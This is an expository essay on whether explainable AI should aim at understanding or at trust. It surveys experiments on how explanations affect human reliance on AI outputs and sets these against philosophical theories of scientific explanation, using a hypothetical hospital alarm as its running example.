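# Should explainable AI aim at understanding or at trust?

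## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Its methods produce, for example, a list of the factors that counted most towards refusing a loan, or a medical scan with shading over the region that influenced the diagnosis. The label is fairly recent, but *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces the concern back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component.

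Researchers disagree about what these explanations should achieve. Many have judged an explanation successful if it leads people to trust the system. Critics, many of them philosophers of science, reply that an explanation should enable people to understand the reasons for a decision and tell when to reject it. Others hold that trust can be well founded without such understanding, for instance when the system has a long record of correct results. The disagreement matters most when a model helps decide a diagnosis, a release from prison or a legal claim. It is hard to follow without a few terms that the field uses loosely.

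### Decisions, black boxes and a hospital alarm

A model here is a function from inputs to an output that a learning program has fitted to past cases. An automated decision is any model output that determines, or helps determine, what happens to someone. This includes both a loan refusal that no human reviews and a risk score that a judge reads before ruling on bail.

A hypothetical hospital ward has an alarm that sounds when a model estimates that a patient's risk of soon deteriorating is above 35%. The model uses two warning signs: a high level of lactate in the blood, which often means that the tissues are short of oxygen, and an age over 75. All the figures are invented.

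| Warning signs present | Risk the model gives | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | Silent |
| High lactate alone | 30% | Silent |
| Age over 75 alone | 20% | Silent |
| Both | 60% | Sounds |

Our patient has both signs, so the model gives 60% and the alarm sounds. Lactate alone raises the risk by 20 points above the 10% baseline and age alone raises it by 10, so the risk would be 40% if the two effects simply added up. The other 20 points appear only when the signs occur together. The model produces a number, a threshold determines whether that number sets off the alarm, and a doctor then has to decide how to respond before any treatment begins.

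Anyone with the table can work out what the alarm will do and why. The alarm is therefore an interpretable model, meaning one simple enough that its users can follow how it reaches each output. Users of a black-box model cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives two possible reasons in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018): the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of arithmetic, are usually too complicated. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release, is secret. The two reasons are independent, so even the ward alarm would be a black box to the nurses if its manufacturer refused to disclose the table's four rows.

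Whether a model is a black box therefore depends partly on who is looking. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) define opacity separately for developers, experts in the field of application and lay users. The type of model does not decide it either. Rule lists and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, have a reputation for clarity, but the computer scientist Zachary Lipton pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that a deep enough tree or an unwieldy enough list can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Rudin, who champions interpretable models, agrees that they have no all-purpose definition. She usually counts a model as interpretable if its designers have constrained its form, for example by limiting it to a few inputs, since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once.

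### Explanations after the fact

The common remedy for a black box is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's output that a separate method produces afterward. An interpretable model is its own explanation, but a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. The ward alarm is small enough to show the main forms of post-hoc explanation.

A feature attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output. For our patient, lactate might rank first and age second. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, both produce such scores. A stand-in model, or surrogate, is a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box. For the ward, it could be the rule "sound the alarm whenever lactate is high". This rule matches the real alarm in three of the four rows but is wrong for patients with high lactate alone, for whom the real alarm stays silent. Fidelity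 is how closely an explanation or a stand-in matches what the original model does. Even in this toy case, a single fidelity figure would depend on which patients were in the ward, because the rule would do worse among younger patients with high lactate than among healthy ones.

There are also answers to what-if questions, which describe what the output would have been if the input had been different. If our patient's lactate had been normal, the model would have given 20%. If the patient had instead been 60, it would have given 30%. The alarm would have stayed silent in both cases.

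None of this explains why the patient is ill. Rudin warns that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank, where asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A model may rely on signs that accompany a disease without causing it. A justification, by contrast, gives reasons that show a decision to be right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it. A doctor who finds our patient grey and short of breath has a justification for treatment that does not depend on the alarm.

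Afroogh and colleagues complain that authors often use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and that those who do distinguish the terms do so in different ways.

### Who receives an explanation

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without asking to whom. They sorted the people involved with a system by role: those who build it, those who operate it, those who use it to make decisions, those affected by the decisions, those whose data it was trained on, and those who audit it. One person can hold several roles, and people's purposes differ by role.

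The developer wants to find faults and fix them. The ward alarm's developer, for example, might use feature attributions to discover that the model relies on some quirk of the hospital's records. This has been the main use in practice. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a 2019 interview study of organisations that use these methods, found that mainly engineers and data scientists used explanations of single outputs, mostly to check models before release, and that end users seldom saw them.

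The doctor has less time and a narrower question, which is whether to act on this output for this patient. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) discuss a case similar to the ward alarm, a model that estimates a heart-failure patient's risk of being readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The clinician gets a high-risk alert and must understand it well enough to decide whether to intervene. Dhar and colleagues choose a ranked bar chart of feature attributions for this purpose, but note that designing for the clinician has left the patient out.

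Like the doctor, a parole officer has both a risk score and knowledge of a particular person. To combine the two, the officer has to know what the score already takes into account. Rudin reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current offence, that judges must somehow factor it in themselves, and that many may not know that they need to. Neither the doctor nor the parole officer will retrain as a computer scientist, as the philosopher Andrés Páez notes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), so an explanation that satisfies the developer may be useless to both.

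The patient's role is harder to define. Tomsett and colleagues disagreed about whether the doctor or the patient decides, since the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient consents to it. A patient choosing between treatments needs reasons to weigh. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026), which describes a system that rewrites one explanation for different readers, presents the patient's need differently. It says that clinicians require a technical view of what each input contributed, while patients require accessible and "non-alarming" communication. The patients' requirement concerns their state of mind as much as the content of the message.

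A defendant often wants an explanation in order to contest the decision, for example as discriminatory. If the case goes to appeal, the defendant's lawyers become auditors of the system. Their audit may be limited, because lawyers can have trouble obtaining even basic information about an AI tool and its effect on their clients, according to *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools for Healthcare* (2025).

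Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, distinguish the questions builders ask from those asked by people affected by a system's decisions. A builder asks "Is the system working as intended?", while an affected person asks "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. These interests can conflict, as when a lender worries that applicants who understand the scoring too well will game it, an example Tomsett and colleagues mention.

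### Two aims

An explanation can aim to make a user accept an output, or it can aim to let the user tell when to reject it.

Suppose the ward's screen reads "Alarm raised: high lactate, age over 75". Both are familiar warning signs, the message sounds sensible, and the doctor goes to the bedside. If the hospital was worried that staff ignore the alarm, the explanation has worked. Now suppose the laboratory rings to say it may have mixed up two blood samples. The doctor needs to know whether the alarm still stands without the lactate reading, but can't tell from the message. A what-if answer would show that with normal lactate the risk would be 20%, below the threshold. The doctor can then set this alarm aside until a new sample comes back, and rely on other signs in the meantime.

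Reliance and appropriate reliance are different aims and call for different tests. Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. A hospital aiming for reliance could count how often doctors respond to alarms. Appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. To test for that, the hospital would also have to find out which alarms were false and whether the doctors had dismissed those in particular.

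The field's own lists of purposes include both aims. Martens and colleagues name five purposes, including raising the acceptance and adoption of a system and revealing erroneous reasoning so that someone can correct it. Herman (2017) drew a similar distinction earlier, in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. An explanation is descriptive if it has the highest fidelity its format allows, and persuasive if it gives up some fidelity to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or expectations. Herman counts simplification as persuasive, as when a researcher cuts a decision tree from 40 levels to 10 so that a person can read it, so a persuasive explanation need not be deceptive. The smaller tree may well help its reader catch a mistake, which means Herman's distinction does not correspond neatly to the one between rejection and acceptance.

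### Where the dispute began

In 2016 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced LIME, a method that explains a single output of any black-box model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour on similar inputs. Much of the later work adopted the title's framing around trust. The paper opens with the concern that people will not use a model they do not trust. It distinguishes trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use. In its first illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted against it, and the doctor can then accept or reject the prediction.

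The paper is less one-sided than its title. It cites evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations, but in its best-known experiment, explanations succeeded by reducing trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training photographs stood on snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

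Two institutions made explainable AI a more important subject in the same year. DARPA, the US military research agency, set up a programme on it whose central objective, according to Afroogh and colleagues, was users' trust. The European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many researchers read as granting a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

Also in 2016, Lipton questioned trust as a goal, asking, "But what is trust?" If it is only confidence that a model will perform well, he observed, then a sufficiently accurate model should be trustworthy and interpretability would serve no purpose. In 2019, Páez argued that the point of explaining a model or a decision is presumably to make it understandable, and that explanation methods have no well-defined goal until someone says what it means for a person to understand one. He added that explanation and trust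 are not related in any simple way, because trust also depends on what a person stands to lose.

*What do algorithms explain?* (Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, 2024) later described the pattern of reasoning that such critics had in mind. An author observes that a model lacks explainability, offers an algorithm to supply it, and expects trust to follow. Renftle and colleagues found no good argument for the last step. People may hear an explanation and remain unconvinced, and they may trust a system without one because of its past performance or its promoters' reputation.

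The field has not settled the question since. In the manifesto *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), which Páez also signed, Longo, Brcic and colleagues state that the main goal of explanations is to make a model understandable to its stakeholders. Afroogh and colleagues follow DARPA in taking users' trust as the primary objective, and conclude that post-hoc explanation is a poor way to achieve it. In medicine, *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) finds the literature still divided over whether explanations must meet scientific and causal standards or good performance may be enough.

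## How explanations change trust and reliance

Lipton asked what trust is, and experiments on explanation are hard to interpret without an answer. Some researchers measure confidence with a questionnaire and others record what people do, but both often call the result trust. The two can differ, since a nurse may feel confident in an alarm but never act on it, or act on it every night only because the hospital requires it.

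### What trust is and when it is warranted

Here, trust means an attitude and reliance means a behaviour. The philosopher Sam Baron's *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of trust that go beyond reliance. In a radio interview about the paper (*AI, reliability and trust*, Philosopher's Zone, 2025), Baron's example of bare reliance was climbing a ladder without thinking too hard. One kind of trust hands over a decision that would normally be ours, much as a power of attorney does. When we trust a system in this way, we also expect that it ought to work as its makers have said it will. The trust we place in a friend who looks after our cat is stronger, because we also expect the friend to feel an obligation. Baron concludes that explainability may be necessary for some kinds of trust, but that those kinds are not appropriate for AI.

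Páez defines trust as involving a decision to accept an output and act on it. He imagines an opaque model with a consistently accurate record and a user who has a clear post-hoc explanation of its behaviour. This user understands the model as well as anyone can but may still decline to act on its output, because that decision also depends on the user's interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk.

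Two doctors who each believe there is a 60% chance that a ward alarm is genuine may still respond differently. If C is the loss from acting on a false alarm and L is the loss from ignoring a genuine one, a doctor who wants to minimize expected loss should act when the chance of a genuine alarm is above C/(C + L). The first doctor only has to repeat a blood test, so C is small. If C is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10%. The second would have to move another patient out of the last intensive-care bed. If C is 3 and L is 1, the threshold is 75%. The first doctor therefore acts and the second does not, although both may have read the same explanation. Such cases underlie Páez's point that explanation and trust are not simply related, although he leaves open whether decision theory can fully capture trust.

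Neither definition specifies when a system deserves trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust in terms of a contract, which is whatever the user counts on the system to do. A system can be trustworthy for one contract, such as getting diagnoses right, but not for another, such as treating two groups of patients equally. A person trusts a system if they believe it can keep the contract and they accept being vulnerable to what it does. By this definition, a person who sees nothing at risk is not trusting the system.

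Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the doctors trust the ward alarm because its screen looks expensive. They would trust it just as much if an engineer secretly made its predictions worse, so their trust is unwarranted, even if the alarm happens to be excellent. Researchers can test whether trust is warranted by measuring how much people trust a system, changing how good it is, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted.

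An explanation can help users decide when to trust a system even when it leaves the system's accuracy unchanged. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall, but whose explanation shows that it is right more often about some kinds of cases than others. A user can then believe it in the cases where it does better and ignore it elsewhere. They also count it as a success when an explanation makes people distrust a bad system, as the explanations of the wolf-and-husky classifier did. But an explanation of a system's reasoning can warrant trust only if it shows the true reasoning and the user has some idea of what good reasoning for the task looks like. A layperson may not know what good reasoning looks like for a specialist's problem, even when reading a clear decision tree.

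### Measuring appropriate reliance

Measuring appropriate reliance requires both the share of correct outputs that a person follows and the share of wrong outputs that they reject. Suppose a system advises on 100 yes-or-no cases and is right in 80. Anyone who rejects one of the 20 wrong outputs ends up with the right answer, since there are only two options.

| User | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | Outputs accepted (of 100) | Correct decisions |
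|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Selective | 70 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| Selective, then swayed by explanations | 76 | 5 | 91 | 81 |

The selective user relies on the system less than the user who accepts everything, but makes better decisions. The last row shows what happens if explanations make the selective user more willing to accept both correct and incorrect outputs. A hospital that counted accepted outputs would see a rise from 78 to 91 and might call the explanations a success, even though the user makes one more mistake than before.

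Let *a* be the share of cases in which the system is right, *f* the share of right outputs the user follows, and *r* the share of wrong outputs the user rejects. The user then decides correctly in *af* + (1 − *a*)*r* of cases. To beat the system alone, the user has to correct more errors than they introduce, so (1 − *a*)*r* must be larger than *a*(1 − *f*). If the system is right 80% of the time, the user must reject wrong outputs at more than four times the rate at which they reject right ones. The selective user does so, rejecting 60% of wrong outputs and 12.5% of right ones. The more accurate the system is, the better the user must be at telling right outputs from wrong ones. If the system is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be above 19, so a user who rejects 60% of wrong outputs can beat the system only by rejecting less than about 3% of right ones.

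Some researchers also take people's initial answers into account. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with AI help. It counted under-reliance when a team failed to adopt correct advice and over-reliance when a team that had been right switched to wrong advice. The teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped, and switched to wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Skill at answering questions did not predict skill at using the AI. Teams of middling ability best balanced the two kinds of error, while one strong team ignored too much good advice and one weak team accepted too much bad advice.

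### Effects on the trust people report

Explanations tend to raise the trust that people express. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, a meta-analysis of 90 studies, Atf and Lewis (2025) found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, which they call moderate. The square of that correlation is 0.04, so differences in explainability are associated with only about 4% of the variation in trust. Most of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires, so the figure mainly reflects attitudes and does not show whether the trust was warranted.

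Other influences can affect trust more than explanations do. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a digital tool that displayed their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of how the tool calculated the footprints had little effect on participants' trust. They trusted it largely because they believed researchers, rather than a company seeking profit, had made it.

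Individual experiments can show larger effects. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) asked people to make loan decisions with an AI system's help and then rate their trust on a five-point scale. The average rating was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones and 4.22 with interactive ones. The presence of an explanation influenced novices the most. These ratings do not show whether the explanations helped anyone spot a bad loan decision.

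### What people do when the system is wrong

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that separate the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first, 27 master's students tried to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could revise their own, then saw an explanation and could revise again. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after they saw the AI's answer (from 3.66 to 3.61), then rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanations therefore made the students more confident in their answers without improving their accuracy.

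The second experiment used the same type of puzzle with 100 students in five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw AI answers, 60% of which were right. One of these groups saw only the answers, while each of the others also saw a written explanation by a language model, a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the answer, or the probability the AI gave to each possible answer. Cohen and colleagues then counted how often people replaced a wrong AI answer with the right one. This is a stricter standard than rejecting the wrong answer, because each puzzle has several options and a person can reject one wrong answer but choose another.

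People who read the fluent written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for people who saw the probabilities. Each group had 20 people who each faced four errors, so these were 13 and 30 corrections out of 80. The August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the differences across the four AI-assisted groups were not statistically significant (p = .055). Differences at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 18 if the type of support had no effect. With such small groups, the result also doesn't show that the formats work equally well.

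Another weakness of the comparison is that it used two AI models. The written explanations came with answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles. One model's mistakes may have been easier to see than the other's. The probabilities also had a drawback, since people who saw them followed 75.8% of the right answers, compared with 84.2% for people who read the explanations. Overall accuracy works out at 60.5% with probabilities and 57% with explanations, while accepting every AI answer would have given 60%.

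The third experiment had quite different results. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. All groups saw answers from ChatGPT-5, and six in ten were again correct.

| Support shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
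| Probabilities for every option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the language model's explanations improved both rates, and only the group that read them outperformed the AI alone. The differences in accuracy were statistically significant. This is good evidence against any general claim that fluent explanations make people gullible. But people still accepted more than half of the AI's errors, and an AI that was right only 60% of the time left a lot of room for improvement. If both rates stayed the same with an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would score about 81%, barely better than if they accepted every answer. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 85%, worse than the AI alone.

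Explanations did harm in an experiment on hiring. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate the suitability of six job applicants, given each applicant's CV and a score from an algorithm. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how much five features, such as the final grade and English skills, had counted for or against the applicant. When the score was wrong, the bars were wrong too. For example, an applicant with an above-average final grade might have a long negative bar beside "final grade". The researchers expected anyone who compared the chart with the CV to notice.

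The charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. They rated their understanding 3.04 out of 5 on average, against 2.58 without the charts. The charts made no difference to stated trust, and when the score was accurate, they had little effect on participants' own ratings. When the score was wrong, people who had seen a chart gave ratings closer to the score than people who had not. The effect was small, and Hunsicker and colleagues found it in an exploratory analysis after their main hypothesis about explanations had failed, so it needs replication. Still, it shows how a trust questionnaire could miss a change in behavior.

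The experiment also comes close to the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because it varied the quality of the system and measured trust under both conditions. Average trust was 2.97 out of 5 for accurate scores and 2.53 for inaccurate ones. Because trust fell when the algorithm got worse, at least some of it was warranted. The drop was probably due to the CVs, since people noticed when a score was not what they had expected, and the charts did not make them more likely to notice.

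All these tasks had low stakes. Cohen and colleagues paid ten shekels for each correct answer, and some of Hunsicker and colleagues' participants were psychology students earning course credit. Jacovi and colleagues argue that research on trust should use only tasks that take real effort and where a mistake would hurt the user. By that standard, these experiments are better evidence about reliance than about trust. Clinicians and judges may also behave differently from these participants.

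### Why explanations persuade

Explanations seem to affect trust partly through their fluency, and a language model can write fluently in support of a right or a wrong answer. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments with 301 people in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues varied the style of language models' explanations. Longer and more elaborate explanations increased people's confidence in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

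Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that the mere availability of an explanation, whatever its content, can lead people to follow a system more and check it less, citing a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues. They also cite work by Lockey and colleagues (2021) in which people trusted inaccurate systems that came with explanations, even nonsensical or overly simple ones. One interpretation is that people take the effort to explain as a sign of good character, as they might with a colleague who volunteers reasons. Another is that an explanation makes people feel that they understand, which is enough to stop them from looking further. The results of the hiring experiment are consistent with both interpretations.

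In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined two other possible causes: an impression of competence and a shift of responsibility. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants made an initial judgement and could change it after seeing an AI recommendation. The model was originally 98% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so the researchers altered the input data until the model was right only half the time. For 102 participants, the recommendation came with SHAP feature attributions.

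People who saw the attributions found the AI more transparent. Across the whole sample, people who found it more transparent also tended to think it more competent and to hold it more responsible for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly were more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice, but not reliably more likely to abandon a wrong judgement for correct advice. Yet among people who held each belief to the same degree, those who found the AI more transparent took less wrong advice. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise a recommendation but also gives them reasons not to. People at work similarly tend to check less carefully when they feel that someone else will answer for the result.

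The evidence for these causes is weaker than the paper's diagram of arrows implies. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether people saw an explanation. The rest of the evidence is correlations with answers to a survey taken after the task, when someone who had just followed the AI's advice might call it competent to justify having done so. In the randomised comparison, seeing an explanation had a correlation of only 0.105 with the amount of wrong advice people took, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 200 participants.

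Misplaced reliance also has causes other than explanations. Hunsicker and colleagues think their participants may have started from the algorithm's number and adjusted too little, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Agreement also persuades people. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the rate at which teams failed to adopt correct advice rose to 64.5% when one AI agreed with their wrong answer.

### What helps people catch errors

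An explanation is more likely to expose an error if the user can check it against something else. In the husky experiment, the explanation pointed to snow, and anyone looking at the photograph could see that snow is no evidence of a wolf. Readers could also compare the LSAT explanations with the questions step by step, because both were arguments in words. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, a reader has to translate the sentences back into shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one possible reason why explanations helped with the LSAT questions but not the visual puzzles. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate its effect, because their experiments also differed in the AI models, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities.

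The hiring experiment fits this idea poorly. Its charts were easy to check against the CVs, as the researchers intended. Being able to check an explanation is apparently not enough if nothing prompts people to do it. Checking takes effort, and a neat chart may make it seem that someone has already done the work.

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that make people think before they accept an answer. Matschak and colleagues recommend, but did not test, having users record their own judgement before they see an explanation and justify any change of mind afterwards. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts in a writing task where some of the AI's plans and drafts contained errors, but not all the differences in over-reliance between them were statistically significant. A drawback of committing to an answer first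 is that people may keep it because they are confident in it, which is sensible only if that confidence is justified. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, when people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 81.8% of the time if they had been least confident in their own and 35.9% of the time if they had been most confident.

Seeing an AI's probabilities can help users decide when to doubt it, provided that the probabilities are lower when the AI is wrong. The puzzle-solving network often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave people a reason to hesitate. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 frequently gave a very high probability to a wrong answer, and people who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. Cohen and colleagues calculated how people in the puzzle experiment would have scored under a fixed rule that accepts the AI's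 answer when its top probability is well ahead of the next one and otherwise keeps the person's answer. The score would have been 69.5%, compared with the 60.5% that the same people achieved when they decided for themselves. The rule was constructed from existing responses, so it still needs to be tested in a new experiment. If it holds up, some of the benefit of a good confidence signal may come from no longer leaving users to choose when to rely on the AI.

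Explanations may also work better when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the user's. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites research in which such explanations improved people's judgement of their own abilities and their decisions about what to delegate.

People can also get help without seeing the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items on which the AI had low confidence. When people saw the AI's two most likely answers, they became much more accurate on the 46 items the AI had answered correctly but did not improve meaningfully on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. This imbalance did not appear when they instead worked through smaller parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answer.

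## What an explanation must contain

The researchers assumed that the texts in their experiments were explanations, and measured what people did after reading them. But people have trusted systems whose explanations were nonsense, so persuading a reader cannot be what makes a text an explanation. Philosophers of science have proposed several other criteria since 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the account that most later ones are responses to.

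Philosophers generally agree that a statement can be accurate and well supported without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guide, which may describe a species correctly without explaining how it develops or why it behaves as it does. Most philosophers also accept factivity, the condition that whatever explains must be true. According to Páez, they usually argue that without this condition we would have to accept phlogiston theory as a genuine explanation, even though it attributed burning to the release of a substance that does not exist.

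### The alarm and the illness

Someone who asks "Why did the alarm sound?" may want to know any of several things. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines a job applicant called Nora whom an algorithm has rejected. When she asks why, she could be asking about the past cases the algorithm learned from, how it learned, the function it ended up with, the numbers that represent her CV, or the particular features that led to her rejection. On our hospital ward, the past cases might explain why the model uses lactate at all, and the number of false alarms staff can tolerate might explain why the threshold is 35%. The doctor at the bedside is probably asking only why the model gave this patient 60%, which set off the alarm.

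The doctor may also want to know why the patient is ill, which, as Rudin warned, is a different question from why the model made its prediction. Páez explains in *Axe the X in XAI* that we can look for the cause of a model's prediction whether or not the features it relies on cause anything outside the model. But if we want to use the model to find the causes of a disease, those features have to reflect the causal structure of the world.

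Suppose the laboratory did mix up the blood samples. The high reading and the patient's age then completely explain the alarm, even though the patient's own lactate is normal and there may be no illness to explain. Now suppose there was no mix-up and the patient has a severe infection. The infection explains the illness and also helps explain the alarm, because it raised the lactate, while the model's table still explains only the alarm.

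### Deriving the event from a law

Hempel's main model of explanation is called deductive-nomological ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"). It treats an explanation as an argument. The premises must be true, they must logically entail that the event occurred, and at least one premise that the argument cannot do without must be a law of nature. For the ward alarm, the argument would run:

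1. The model gives a risk of 60% to any patient who has high lactate and is over 75, and the alarm sounds whenever the risk is above 35%.
2. This patient has high lactate and is over 75.
3. Therefore, the alarm sounded for this patient.

Anyone who knew the premises could have expected the alarm. For Hempel, understanding why an event happened means seeing that it was to be expected.

It is unclear whether premise 1 is a law. Hempel counted "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" as a law, but not "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald", which could be true only by accident and could not explain why any member is bald. Unlike the school board statement, premise 1 covers every future patient, but it concerns a single device. Philosophers have not agreed on what makes a generalisation a law, so Hempel's model does not settle the matter.

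The best-known difficulty involves a flagpole. We can derive the length of its shadow from its height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and this seems to explain the shadow. We can also derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, the same angle and the same laws, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. The alarm raises the same problem. It sounds only when both signs are present, so anyone who hears it can deduce from the table that the patient is over 75, but the alarm does not explain the patient's age.

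The philosopher Wesley Salmon found a different fault. In his example, no man who regularly takes birth-control pills becomes pregnant, and John Jones regularly takes them, so he will not become pregnant. The argument has the right form, but the pills are irrelevant. Similarly, we could add to premise 1 that the patient has a bed by the window. The premise would still be true, because every such patient with both signs sets off the alarm, but the window has nothing to do with it. A common diagnosis of both faults is that an explanation has to cite causes, which a valid argument from true premises may fail to do.

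### Explaining what was only probable

Hempel proposed an inductive-statistical model for events that no law guarantees. Its premises only have to make the event highly probable. For example, if penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection, then the fact that Jones took it explains his recovery.

The model's inputs fully determine whether the alarm sounds, so this account is more useful for explaining the illness than the alarm. Suppose the model's figures are right, and 60% of patients with both signs deteriorate. That is barely high enough to make deterioration expected. Among patients with high lactate alone the figure is 30%, so Hempel's model provides no explanation when one of them deteriorates. Salmon thought this was a mistake. He argued that when an outcome really is a matter of chance, we understand unlikely results as well as likely ones.

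Salmon's alternative was to list every factor that alters the probability, give the probability for each combination of factors, and say which combination applies to the case. The ward's table has this form. If it included every relevant factor, it would explain equally well why one patient with both signs deteriorated and why another did not, and Salmon accepted this. But probabilities alone do not reveal causes. The same pattern of dependence could appear if a shortage of oxygen caused both high lactate and deterioration, or if high lactate caused the shortage, which then caused deterioration, but a doctor would treat the two cases differently.

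### Tracing processes and mechanisms

Salmon later based his account of explanation on physical processes instead of probabilities. A causal process, in his sense, can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball stays on the ball as it flies, whereas a change to the edge of a moving shadow disappears unless something keeps producing it. A causal interaction occurs when two causal processes meet and change each other, as when two cars collide and dent. We explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led to it. For the alarm, we would follow the blood from the patient's arm to the laboratory's analyser, then the electrical signals from the analyser to the computer and the loudspeaker.

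Salmon's account rules out the shadow as an explanation of the flagpole's height, but it doesn't rule out every irrelevant factor. A billiard cue gives the ball both momentum and a spot of chalk, and the ball carries both across the table. Only the momentum explains where the next ball goes, and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock pointed out that nothing in Salmon's account singles it out. Similarly, the ward's computer receives the lactate reading, the patient's name and the time of the test through the same wires, and the account doesn't identify which of them explains the computer's output.

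A complete trace can also leave something out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if we followed every molecule in a gas as it expanded into a larger container, we would still miss that a great many other paths would have produced the same final pressure. Similarly, a record of every electrical signal behind the alarm would omit that any lactate reading above the cut-off would have set it off.

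Other philosophers explain events by describing mechanisms. Machamer, Darden and Craver, in *Thinking About Mechanisms* (2000), describe mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, they and their successors have mostly avoided strict definitions and try to capture how scientists use the word. The alarm's parts would include the analyser, the patient record, the table of risks and the loudspeaker. A mechanistic explanation would describe what each part does and how they work together.

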